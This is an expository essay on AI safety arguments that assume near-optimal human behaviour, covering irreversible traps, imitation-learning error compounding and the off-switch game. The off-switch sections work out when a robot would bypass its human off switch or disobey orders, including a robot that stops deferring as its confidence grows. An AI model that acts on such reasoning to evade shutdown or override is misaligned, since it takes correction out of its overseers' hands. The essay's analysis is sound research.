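# AI safety arguments that assume a near-optimal human policy, and what happens when that policy makes big mistakes

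## Why safety arguments rely on a human policy

In research on AI safety, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chess program has a policy, and so does a nurse, even if nobody has written it down. The human policy is the way a person or team actually acts or judges, including mistakes. Many proposals for building safe AI systems rely on a human policy. The system may learn from it, defer to it, ask it for help, stay close to it, or submit work to it for grading. Some proposals replace the human with a proxy policy, such as a model trained to imitate people.

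These proposals usually come with an argument, sometimes a theorem, that the resulting system will be safe or useful. The argument makes an assumption about how good the human policy is, often that it is near-optimal, which means close to the best possible policy by some stated measure. Real people make mistakes, and a few of those mistakes are enormous. Since much of machine learning doesn't involve a human, this section first explains why researchers include one in these proposals.

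### Reward, discounting and regret

Most of the theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward. By convention, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it.

A total over unlimited time can be infinite, so theorists usually discount: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number a little below 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, also multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the value between 0 and 1:

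V = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), averaged over whatever chance is involved.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning in very general environments, measures this by the effective horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, and all steps from 1,000 onwards together carry about 0.004 per cent. An agent with this discount factor has almost no reason to avoid a disaster due at step 1,000.

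Regret is the value an agent loses compared with a stated policy. That policy is usually the best one for the environment, which somebody who knew the environment fully would choose. Theorists say an agent has learned its environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T over a million steps is 1,000, or a thousandth of a point per step. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount at every step.

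An action is irreversible if nothing the agent does afterwards can restore what it had before. Kosoy calls the resulting state a "trap", in which the agent's regret must grow linearly. Here, a big mistake is an action that destroys a large part of the achievable value and that nobody can undo. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

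### Heaven or Hell

A small example shows what goes wrong without that assumption. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the agent can never leave either state. The agent may know all of this without knowing which action leads to which state. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) calls this example "Heaven and hell" and shows that if each action is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 over T steps. The thesis on general environments credits a version of the example to work by Marcus Hutter from 2005.

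If the agent chooses the first action with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T when the first action is the good one and pT when the second is. These add up to T, so randomising cannot bring the worst-case expected regret below T/2. Thinking harder does not help, because the two possible worlds look exactly alike until the agent has acted. A cautious third option does not help either. If the agent could wait for a reward of 0.5 per step, waiting forever would lose T/2 in both worlds.

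Kosoy's variant is a little closer to ordinary life. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once puts it in a trap. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent with no prior knowledge must have linear regret in at least one of the two environments, because an untried action might be the only way to a good outcome or might lead to the trap, so both avoiding it and testing it are risky.

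Plaut and colleagues sort the escapes that researchers have found into three kinds.

Some approaches assume that errors are recoverable. The environment may occasionally reset the agent, or the agent may always be able to get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to get the same effect is to score the agent only on whether it does as well as possible from its current state. An agent trapped where every action is equally worthless then gets a perfect score.

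Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally, in this forgiving sense, in every environment a computer could simulate. To have this guarantee, an agent must try everything infinitely often. They proved that, if no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum, then with probability 1 every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, since an agent that can no longer reach anything dangerous has lost most of what it could normally do. The theorem gives no timeframe and concerns a far broader guarantee than any deployed product has, so it is not a forecast about particular systems.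 But it counts heavily against the hope that a sufficiently thorough learner will become safe on its own.

Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe or one policy known to be safe. Kosoy notes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish, so the difficulty is transferring it to the agent. Someone can write it out as a formal specification, or a human can take part while the agent learns. Taking part is the more attractive option because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

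The agent's remaining option is to ask for help from a mentor, a policy that can supply an action or take control. In Heaven or Hell, a mentor who knows the good action reduces the agent's expected regret from T/2 to zero with one answer. If the mentor names the wrong action with probability ε, the expected regret is εT. When ε is one in a thousand and T is a million steps, the agent's expected loss is 1,000, compared with 500,000 without help. But this regret is still linear in T, so by theorists' usual standard the agent has failed to learn.

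Training the system in a laboratory or a simulation, where mistakes do no harm, avoids all three to the extent that the training setting matches the world. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not contain, where it must again choose between two actions it hasn't tried.

So far the agent has known what counts as reward. In most of the cases that worry safety researchers it does not, which is another reason to involve people. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, without any way of learning the true reward function, every policy has a worst-case loss of at least half the gap between the best and worst achievable values. For example, a policy that loses 30 per cent of that gap under one reward function loses 70 per cent if the function is reversed, so that whatever was good is now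 equally bad. An agent with no evidence about goals cannot rule out either function. Human behaviour is the obvious evidence, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that it helps only together with some assumption about how people turn their goals into actions.

### Five roles for a human policy

The human, or the proxy, enters the proposals in five roles.

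- Evidence about goals: in an assistance game, for which *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) develops learning methods, an assistant that does not know the reward infers it from what the human does.
- Holder of the off switch: in the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what the human wants can leave the human free to turn it off, and has reason to do so as long as the human decides well.
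- Mentor: in delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's proposal, the agent hands a decision to a human advisor whenever it cannot establish that its own choice is safe.
- Base policy: in KL-regularised fine-tuning, training rewards a system for good results and penalises it for departing from a trusted policy, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of the difference between two probability distributions, as the measure of departure.
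- Judge: in debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human decides which of them has won.

One person can fill several roles at once. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a forerunner of the mentor proposal, the advisor knows the environment and the reward but the agent knows neither, so the advisor's actions both guide the agent and give it evidence about the reward.

How good the human has to be varies a great deal, even within a single line of work. The first theorem for that forerunner required an advisor whose most likely action is always the best one, which Kosoy later described as a rather strong assumption. The 2019 result has a much weaker requirement, that the advisor avoid traps and have some small chance of taking a best action. Following the human as closely as possible is also not always desirable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues that a robot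 that blindly obeys orders from someone who is not perfectly rational gives up the chance to do better than that person.

### The plant operator

A single example can illustrate all five roles. An operator runs a chemical plant and makes thousands of decisions about temperatures, flow rates, and when to start and drain each batch. Almost all of them are good. Some are slightly off and lose an hour's output, which a better decision the next day can make up. But at each decision there is also a probability ε that the operator opens a valve that destroys the plant, after which no decision matters because there is no plant left to run.

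The plant survives n decisions with probability (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the chance of losing the plant within 10,000 decisions is about 1 per cent. If ε is one in ten thousand, it is about 63 per cent. These two operators are hard to tell apart by watching them, because even the one with the higher error rate would get through the first 1,000 decisions without opening the valve about nine times in ten.

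An AI system might learn from this operator, consult the operator or take over the job. It might study the operator's logs to find out what the plant is for. The operator might be able to switch the system off, or might answer when it asks what to do. Engineers might train a model on the logs and penalise the new system for deviating from that model, or they might have the operator grade the system's plans. In each arrangement, the simplest way to argue that the result is safe is to assume that the operator never opens the valve.

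People have made roughly this argument about a real plant. On 23 April 2004 an explosion at the Formosa Plastics works in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. An operator meant to empty a reactor that had just been washed out, but went to the wrong one, bypassed a safety interlock and released hot vinyl chloride under pressure. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) put human factors first among the key issues in its report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). The CSB also described two similar earlier incidents. In 2003 an operator at the company's Baton Rouge plant opened the bottom valve on the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, and in February 2004 an operator at Illiopolis bypassed a bottom-valve interlock.

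A 1999 analysis by the plant's previous owner, Borden Chemical, identified a massive release of vinyl chloride as a possible outcome but concluded that the existing interlock was enough to prevent a serious accident. That conclusion assumed that operators would not bypass the interlock. The assumption probably held on nearly every working day at the plant, but it failed when an operator mistakenly bypassed the interlock.

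No usable safety argument can include everything an operator might do wrong, and many of the omissions are harmless. A theorem that leaves out the badly set temperatures may be slightly less accurate, but its conclusion may still hold. It is much less clear whether the theorem can also leave out the mistake with the valve, and the answer may differ between a system that learns from the operator, one that asks the operator for help, and one that replaces the operator.

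## What "near-optimal" can mean, and which mistakes it allows

An operator who has run a chemical plant for ten years without an accident is very good at the job in the everyday sense, but might still open the wrong valve one day. Safety arguments use at least five measures of near-optimality, and such an operator is near-optimal by some of them but not by others.

### Five readings

One reading of "near-optimal" is small average regret, meaning that the human loses little value per decision compared with the best policy. Suppose the plant earns one point per decision until somebody destroys it by opening the valve. Over 1,000 decisions, an operator who opens the valve with probability one in a million at each decision loses about half a point in expectation, which is excellent by this measure. A colleague who sets the temperature slightly wrong and loses 0.0005 points every time, but never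 opens the valve, has about the same average regret with no risk of destroying the plant. Average regret also depends on the number of decisions. Over a million decisions, the first operator loses about 37 per cent of the achievable total in expectation.

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that average performance is enough when stakes are low, meaning that we care very little about any small number of decisions. Suppose an AI system makes T decisions, ρ is the most that any one of them can lose if the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions that pass before engineers can retrain the system. Christiano wants the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to be at most a constant times ρk√T. Take the constant as 1, and let each decision be worth one point. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, a million decisions may lose 10,000 points,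 or 1 per cent of the total. If a single decision can destroy the whole plant, ρ is about a million and the permitted loss is ten billion points out of a possible one million, so the bound rules out nothing. Good average performance is therefore enough for the operator's decisions about temperature but not for decisions about the valve. Christiano does not claim that a low-stakes world is safe, since things could still deteriorate through many small steps that people fail to understand.

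Another reading requires the best action to be the human's most likely one in every situation. Kosoy's first theorem about advisors assumes this. The plant operator meets this condition, but so would somebody who makes the right choice 51 per cent of the time and opens the valve the other 49. The condition is useful because it lets the agent find the best action by asking many times and taking the most common answer. If an operator choosing between two actions is right 60 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98 per cent of the time. The condition also excludes some safe operators, such as one who usually picks the slightly worse of two almost equally good temperatures.

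Theorists can also restrict big mistakes directly, by requiring their probability to be zero or below some bound. Kosoy's later theorem requires the probability to be zero and assumes little else about the advisor. The plant operator fails that requirement because the chance of opening the valve isn't zero, but meets the weaker one if that chance is below the bound.

A human can also be called near-optimal if they are right on all but a fraction ε of cases drawn from a stated distribution. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use this measure for a policy that imitates an expert, where ε is the probability that the two choose differently in a situation drawn from the distribution. Some debate protocols tolerate a human judge who is wrong on a small fraction of questions.

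This definition allows the errors to fall on the same cases every time. Suppose the operator always makes a mistake when restarting a reactor after a wash, but handles everything else correctly. If restarts make up one case in a thousand, the operator is right on 99.9 per cent of cases and qualifies for ε = 0.001. If a new schedule makes restarts one case in ten, the same operator is wrong on 10 per cent of cases. A system that chooses which questions to put to the operator could raise that to 100 per cent by asking only about restarts.

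The weakest reading is that the human is near-optimal in familiar situations, with no claim about others. The operator probably qualifies, provided somebody can say what counts as familiar. In his research agenda, Plaut attributes many safety failures to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and the ones it meets. He suggests that an agent should act cautiously when it detects such a shift, for example by asking for help. He also notes that detection has been studied widely in image classification but less in agents, where he sees the greatest risks. Asking for help works well at the plant if the situation is new to the agent but routine for the operator. If nobody at the plant has seen anything like it, the agent has no reason under this reading to trust the answer.

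### Survival over many decisions

The plant operator's chance of surviving n decisions was (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the chance of a fatal error at each decision. If every error is fatal, an operator who is right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 decisions and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000, even though that accuracy sounds near-optimal.

| Chance of a fatal error per decision | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 | Survives 1,000,000 |
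|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 16 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 94% |

Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent over n decisions requires ε to be below about 0.01/n. Any given error rate is therefore acceptable only for a limited number of decisions, and a system that decides a thousand times faster than the operator reaches that limit a thousand times sooner. Checking that a person meets such a bound is also hard. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is below one in a million, an observer would have to watch about three million decisions without seeing a fatal error.

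The bottom row of the table uses the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation, which *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives as about one in 16 million flights. The paper adds that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by roughly a factor of a hundred. So people can reach error rates this low, but the figure is for whole flights, each of which involves many decisions by pilots, controllers and mechanics who can catch one another's mistakes. It doesn't support the assumption that an individual has an error rate of one in 16 million.

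The formula assumes that errors are independent, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose one operator in a thousand has learned a fatal procedure and always follows it, while the other 999 never make a fatal error. An operator picked at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the first decision right and the same chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, because one person makes all the errors. Reflection can also make errors dependent. An operator inclined to do something drastic might wonder why today's decision was so unlike all the earlier ones, and check before acting. That would lower the risk below the formula's estimate, unless whatever caused the mistake also affected the check.

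### Which errors voting removes

Frequent small errors are the easiest to deal with. If an operator's temperature settings scatter around the best value with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the average of 25 independent settings has a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees.

Voting can also prevent rare big errors if it happens before anyone acts. Suppose three operators vote on each action, and each independently votes for a fatal one with probability ε = 0.001. The majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about three in a million, so the chance of surviving 10,000 decisions rises from 0.005 per cent to about 97 per cent. Averaging the votes would work badly, because if two operators want a valve closed and one wants it fully open, the average leaves it one-third open. Nor does it help if an operator's actions are good on average over the year, because good actions on other days cannot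 undo an explosion.

Neither method removes systematic errors, because asking again, or asking somebody else, produces the same wrong answer. If all three operators rely on a mislabelled gauge, they will vote unanimously for the wrong valve. If each operator still errs once in a thousand decisions, but only a tenth of those errors come from a cause that misleads all three at once, the majority is wrong about once in 10,000 decisions. The chance of surviving 10,000 decisions then drops from 97 per cent to about 36.

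One person at Illiopolis and another at Baton Rouge made nearly the same mistake of confusing one reactor with another at their site. The similarity makes a shared cause, such as the layout or the procedure, more likely than two unrelated lapses, and suggests that shared causes are common.

An error can also be rare, big and systematic at once. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* argues that rare, high-risk events can occur even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an event is or how much it matters. If operators all think an interlock makes a massive release impossible, they will all take the same risk when the occasion arises. That occasion may be so rare that their records look perfect until then.

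### How an imitator's errors compound

A proxy policy trained to imitate the operator adds its own errors, and these can grow even if the operator is perfect. The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the operator's action in each recorded situation. A careful operator keeps the reactor's pressure within a narrow band, so the logs contain almost no examples from outside it. If a small error by the imitator lets the pressure leave the band, the imitator has little or no training data for the new situation and is more likely to make another error, which may move the pressure even further from the band.

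Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, it is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, π* is the expert, π is the imitator, and ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. Roughly, the imitator has T chances to make its first error, each with probability ε, and that error can spoil up to T steps. With T at 1,000 and ε at one in 100,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each error spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.01.

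The quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so it is not a weakness of the proof. In an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own previous output, so one wrong answer makes the following ones wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. By the formula they give, a model with an error rate of one in 10,000 in training makes about 47 errors on average in a sequence of 1,000, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

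Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound under two conditions. The error rate ε must hold in the situations the imitator reaches, and a single wrong action must add at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The imitator's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. To prove this, they let the imitator act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Increasing t by one adds at most u to the loss, and adds nothing if the imitator and the expert agree at that step.

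u depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. For a badly set temperature, u might be one or two steps' worth of output, and the loss grows only linearly with T. For the open valve, u is as large as the remaining horizon, and the bound returns to T²ε.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches. Engineers train an imitator on the expert's records, let it act, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the data and train again. In tests on a racing video game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But at a chemical plant, letting a half-trained imitator act could be fatal. The operator would also have to say what to do in situations that a competent operator would never have got into, and an assumption of good judgement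 in familiar situations doesn't apply to those answers.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert does no better than behaviour cloning. Knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action is more useful, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) studies how that knowledge can reduce the quadratic loss.

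In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that behaviour cloning often does better than the classical bound suggests. They train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to something the expert did, and they analyse whole sequences of actions instead of adding up errors step by step. Their main result for deterministic experts, who always do the same thing in the same situation, also assumes that the learner's set of candidate policies contains the expert's and that the same parameters govern every time step. The imitator's shortfall in payoff relative to the expert then grows only linearly with the horizon when each step is worth up to one point, and not at all when the total payoff has a fixed range. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the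 horizon.

If the expert sometimes acts at random, however, as the plant operator does, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to recoverability can make it linear. In either case, Foster and colleagues measure the loss against the expert and do not assume that the expert is optimal. A perfect copy of an operator who opens the valve once in a million decisions would open it just as often and have no loss by this measure.

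Compounding can be far worse for machines with continuous controls, such as dials and motors. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance quickly die away. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

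Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps their own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would keep either system steady but would imitate the expert poorly. This result applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, with at most simple random noise added. If the system may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method of learning from the expert's records alone avoids exponential growth in every case. Behaviour cloning avoids it when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

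*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. In action chunking, the imitator commits to several actions in a row without checking the state between them. In a stable system, this prevents the imitator's reactions to its own errors from amplifying them. For systems that are unstable without control, engineers can instead add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the records show how the expert corrects a disturbance. On one simulated robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

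Both remedies assume that the expert can recover from moderate disturbances. That is reasonable for a temperature dial, which engineers could safely nudge while the operator works. They could not safely open the valve, so the records would still contain no example of what to do after it opens, if anything can be done.

### A small region of inputs

The imitator fails when it leaves the situations in its training data, and people may have a similar weakness. Wei Dai, who wrote several of the posts listed in Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety*, used to think people have the equivalent of software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases. He later thought people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes him as saying that human safety in that case amounts to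 "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs."

A good record in ordinary conditions fits both views. Suppose the operator errs on 0.1 per cent of familiar cases and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and only one case in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The overall error rate is about 0.105 per cent, which an observer could hardly distinguish from 0.1. If new technology then makes a fifth of the cases unfamiliar, the rate rises to about 10 per cent. If the operator's errors were instead a few scattered bugs, the same change would make little difference. An AI system that searches for whatever will win the operator's approval could also find the inputs that cause errors much faster than they would turn up by chance.

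Dai's argument relies on an analogy with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs only slightly different from their training data. People are not obviously that brittle. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one humans evolved in, and people often notice when their intuition and reasoning disagree, and slow down. But intuition and reasoning can also be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, and some false arguments are very persuasive. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that someone who has judged familiar cases well will also judge unfamiliar ones well, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how wide the range of cases is in which human judgment is reliable.

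One way to keep people inside the region is to split a big task into small, familiar decisions and use votes to catch the occasional error. This works if the errors are independent. If three voters each err once in a thousand times, majority votes on 1,000 decisions have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of producing any wrong answer. But the parts of a big task usually share assumptions, so one false belief can produce hundreds of small errors in the same direction. The parts also depend on one another, so the damage from an error has little to do with the size of the decision. For example, a single wrong character can crash a program.

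Some researchers hope to avoid this by treating catastrophe separately. The system would only need to stay well clear of anything irreversible, which may be much easier to learn than matching good human judgement everywhere. At the plant, that could mean never opening a bottom valve on a pressurised reactor, even though this would cause some delays. The approach is much less convincing for a task such as preventing a nuclear war, where avoiding catastrophe is the task itself and one misjudgement about an adversary could affect every decision.

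## How a small error rate can reverse a safety result

Suppose a theorem assumes that an operator never opens the fatal valve, but the real operator opens it once in a million decisions. The theorem's conclusion may still be almost true for that operator, or it may be false. A result is knife-edge if its conclusion reverses when an assumption changes by an arbitrarily small amount, or by an amount too small to rule out in practice.

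One way to test for this is to make the assumed human policy slightly worse and work out how much of the guarantee is left. At each decision, the human's choice is replaced with the worst one available with probability δ. If the loss is at most Cδ for some moderate constant C, the guarantee weakens in proportion and the error can be left out of the argument. If the guarantee fails as soon as δ is above zero, or C is enormous, the result is knife-edge. In Heaven or Hell, the loss from a mentor's errors is δT, so C equals T, and an agent with a million steps left needs a far better mentor than an agent with ten.

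A small error rate can reverse a safety result for at least three reasons. The proof may assume that people never make mistakes, when in fact they make them rarely. The result may depend on a decision threshold that a small change can cross. Or the error rate may stay fixed over an unlimited horizon.

Suppose an agent asks an operator which of two valves is safe. The agent starts with even odds and assumes that the operator never errs. One wrong answer makes it certain that the fatal valve is safe, and no later answer can change that belief, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the agent had allowed for one error in 1,000 independent answers, the wrong answer would have given it odds of 999 to 1 that the fatal valve was safe. One correct answer would then have brought the odds back to even, and another would have made them 999 to 1 in favour of the safe valve.

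The unlimited horizon causes trouble even if the agent's model of the operator is perfect. With discount factor γ, a plant that its operator destroys with probability ε at each decision keeps this fraction of its maximum value:

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If ε is one in 1,000, this is 0.91 for γ = 0.99, 0.09 for γ = 0.9999 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999999. If ε is zero, it is 1 for every γ. A theorem about the limit as γ approaches 1 therefore gives opposite conclusions for a perfect operator and for one with any fixed nonzero error rate. A theorist can avoid the reversal by fixing the horizon in advance or requiring the error rate to shrink as the horizon grows.

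### The off-switch game

The best-studied decision threshold comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which reduces shutting down an AI system to a single decision. A robot is considering an action. Its objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her, and she knows which it is. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

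Let G be the expected gain from good outcomes, which is the probability that the action is good times its average benefit when it is. Let H be the expected harm from bad outcomes, calculated the same way. Acting at once is worth G − H, and not acting is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth G, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. G is never less than G − H or 0, so deferring is at least as good as either alternative. If the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, it strictly prefers to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot might have, and compare the result to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

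Now suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eH, which is more than G − H only if

e < H/(G + H).

| Robot's belief about the action | G | H | Acting | Deferring, e = 5% | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.9, −50 with 0.1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8.3 | 36% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −50 with 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.38 | 4.8% |
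| +10 with probability 0.999, −50 with 0.001 | 9.99 | 0.05 | 9.94 | 9.49 | 0.5% |

A robot that sees a 10 per cent chance of harm will defer to a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, and would still defer if she erred 30 per cent of the time. A robot that sees a 1 per cent chance of harm will bypass the same human. By its own estimate it gains only 0.02 points by doing so, because bypassing and deferring have almost the same expected value near the threshold error rate. But its behaviour changes completely, and the off switch no longer works. If the robot is overconfident and the true chance of harm is 10 per cent, bypassing her yields an average of 4 points per decision, whereas deferring would yield 8.3.

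If H is greater than G, the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, which it does once e exceeds G/(G + H). This makes the robot less useful, but the human does not lose control of it.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident, so a robot that defers at first may later stop. Suppose it starts with no information about how often its proposals cause harm and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of harm at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless cases in a row. With the same payoffs, after 95 harmless cases it stops deferring to a human who errs 5 per cent of the time. If the true chance of harm is 2 per cent, deferring would still be better, but there is about a 15 per cent chance that the first 95 cases will all be harmless and the robot will stop.

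Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case where the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot is sure the action is worth 10, deferring to someone who wrongly stops it with probability δ is worth 10(1 − δ). The robot is therefore indifferent between acting and deferring to a perfect human, and any error rate above zero makes acting better. This result depends on exact certainty, however. A robot that assigns a 1 per cent chance to the action being harmful will tolerate an error rate of up to 4.8 per cent, a low rate, but one that some people can achieve on some tasks.

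A robot's refusal to defer isn't always a failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also calculate that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it artificially uncertain to get more deference reduces its value. The reduction is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

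### Wrongful vetoes and overlooked harm

The human can err by stopping a good action, which is a wrongful veto, or by allowing a bad one, which means overlooking harm. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the two errors separate probabilities. If v is the chance that she vetoes a good action and m the chance that she misses a harmful one, deferring is worth (1 − v)G − mH, and it beats acting when

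vG < (1 − m)H.

If v is zero, deferring is never worse than acting, however much harm the human overlooks, because at worst she approves everything and the robot does what it would have done anyway. Even if m is zero and she catches every harmful action, the robot will bypass her once v exceeds H/G. For the robot that estimates a 1 per cent chance of harm, H/G is about 5 per cent.

Suppose one supervisor of that robot approves every good proposal but misses 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Deferring to him is worth 9.405, slightly more than the 9.4 from acting without asking, so the robot defers to him. A second supervisor catches every harmful proposal but wrongly vetoes 6 per cent of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth 9.306, so the robot acts without asking her. If the chance of harm is really 10 per cent, higher than the robot estimated, deferring to the negligent supervisor is worth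 4.05 on average and deferring to the cautious one is worth 8.46. A robot's willingness to defer is therefore poor evidence that its supervisor offers any protection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the human mostly gets unimportant decisions wrong. She allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her choices are. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

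Δ = σ² × (average slope of the human's approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's value. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch. As σ shrinks, only that loss remains.

This model makes big mistakes extremely unlikely. With payoffs of +10 and −50 and a 1 per cent chance of harm, the robot defers until β reaches about 3.4. At that point the human wrongly vetoes 5 per cent of good actions but overlooks the harmful one only about once in 2.4 million times. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a similar assumption in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. The human reports preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot learns her tastes from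 these reports. She struggles to tell similar options apart but is almost always right when the difference is large. They too find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

Such noise is plausible in the butter example, but it does not describe the operator at Illiopolis, who went to the wrong reactor. When someone hasn't recognised the situation they are in, the size of the potential harm does little to prevent the mistake. Benavoli and colleagues criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing an erring human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. That is an odd way to model a person, but with only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one, so the inequality with v and m holds whatever caused the mistake.

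### Obeying an imperfect human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* studies an interaction with many rounds, unlike the off-switch game, in which the human answers a single question. In each round, the human gives the robot an order and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as speed or comfort. She knows the weights, but the robot has to estimate them from her orders. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much more reward it gets than it would by always obeying.

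According to one of the paper's theorems, the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, so any δ above zero makes some disobedience optimal. The amount of disobedience is eventually proportional to δ, because as the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the truth, the probability that it obeys converges on the probability that the order is the best one. If the human gives a suboptimal order 1 per cent of the time, the robot ends up disobeying about 1 per cent of the time.

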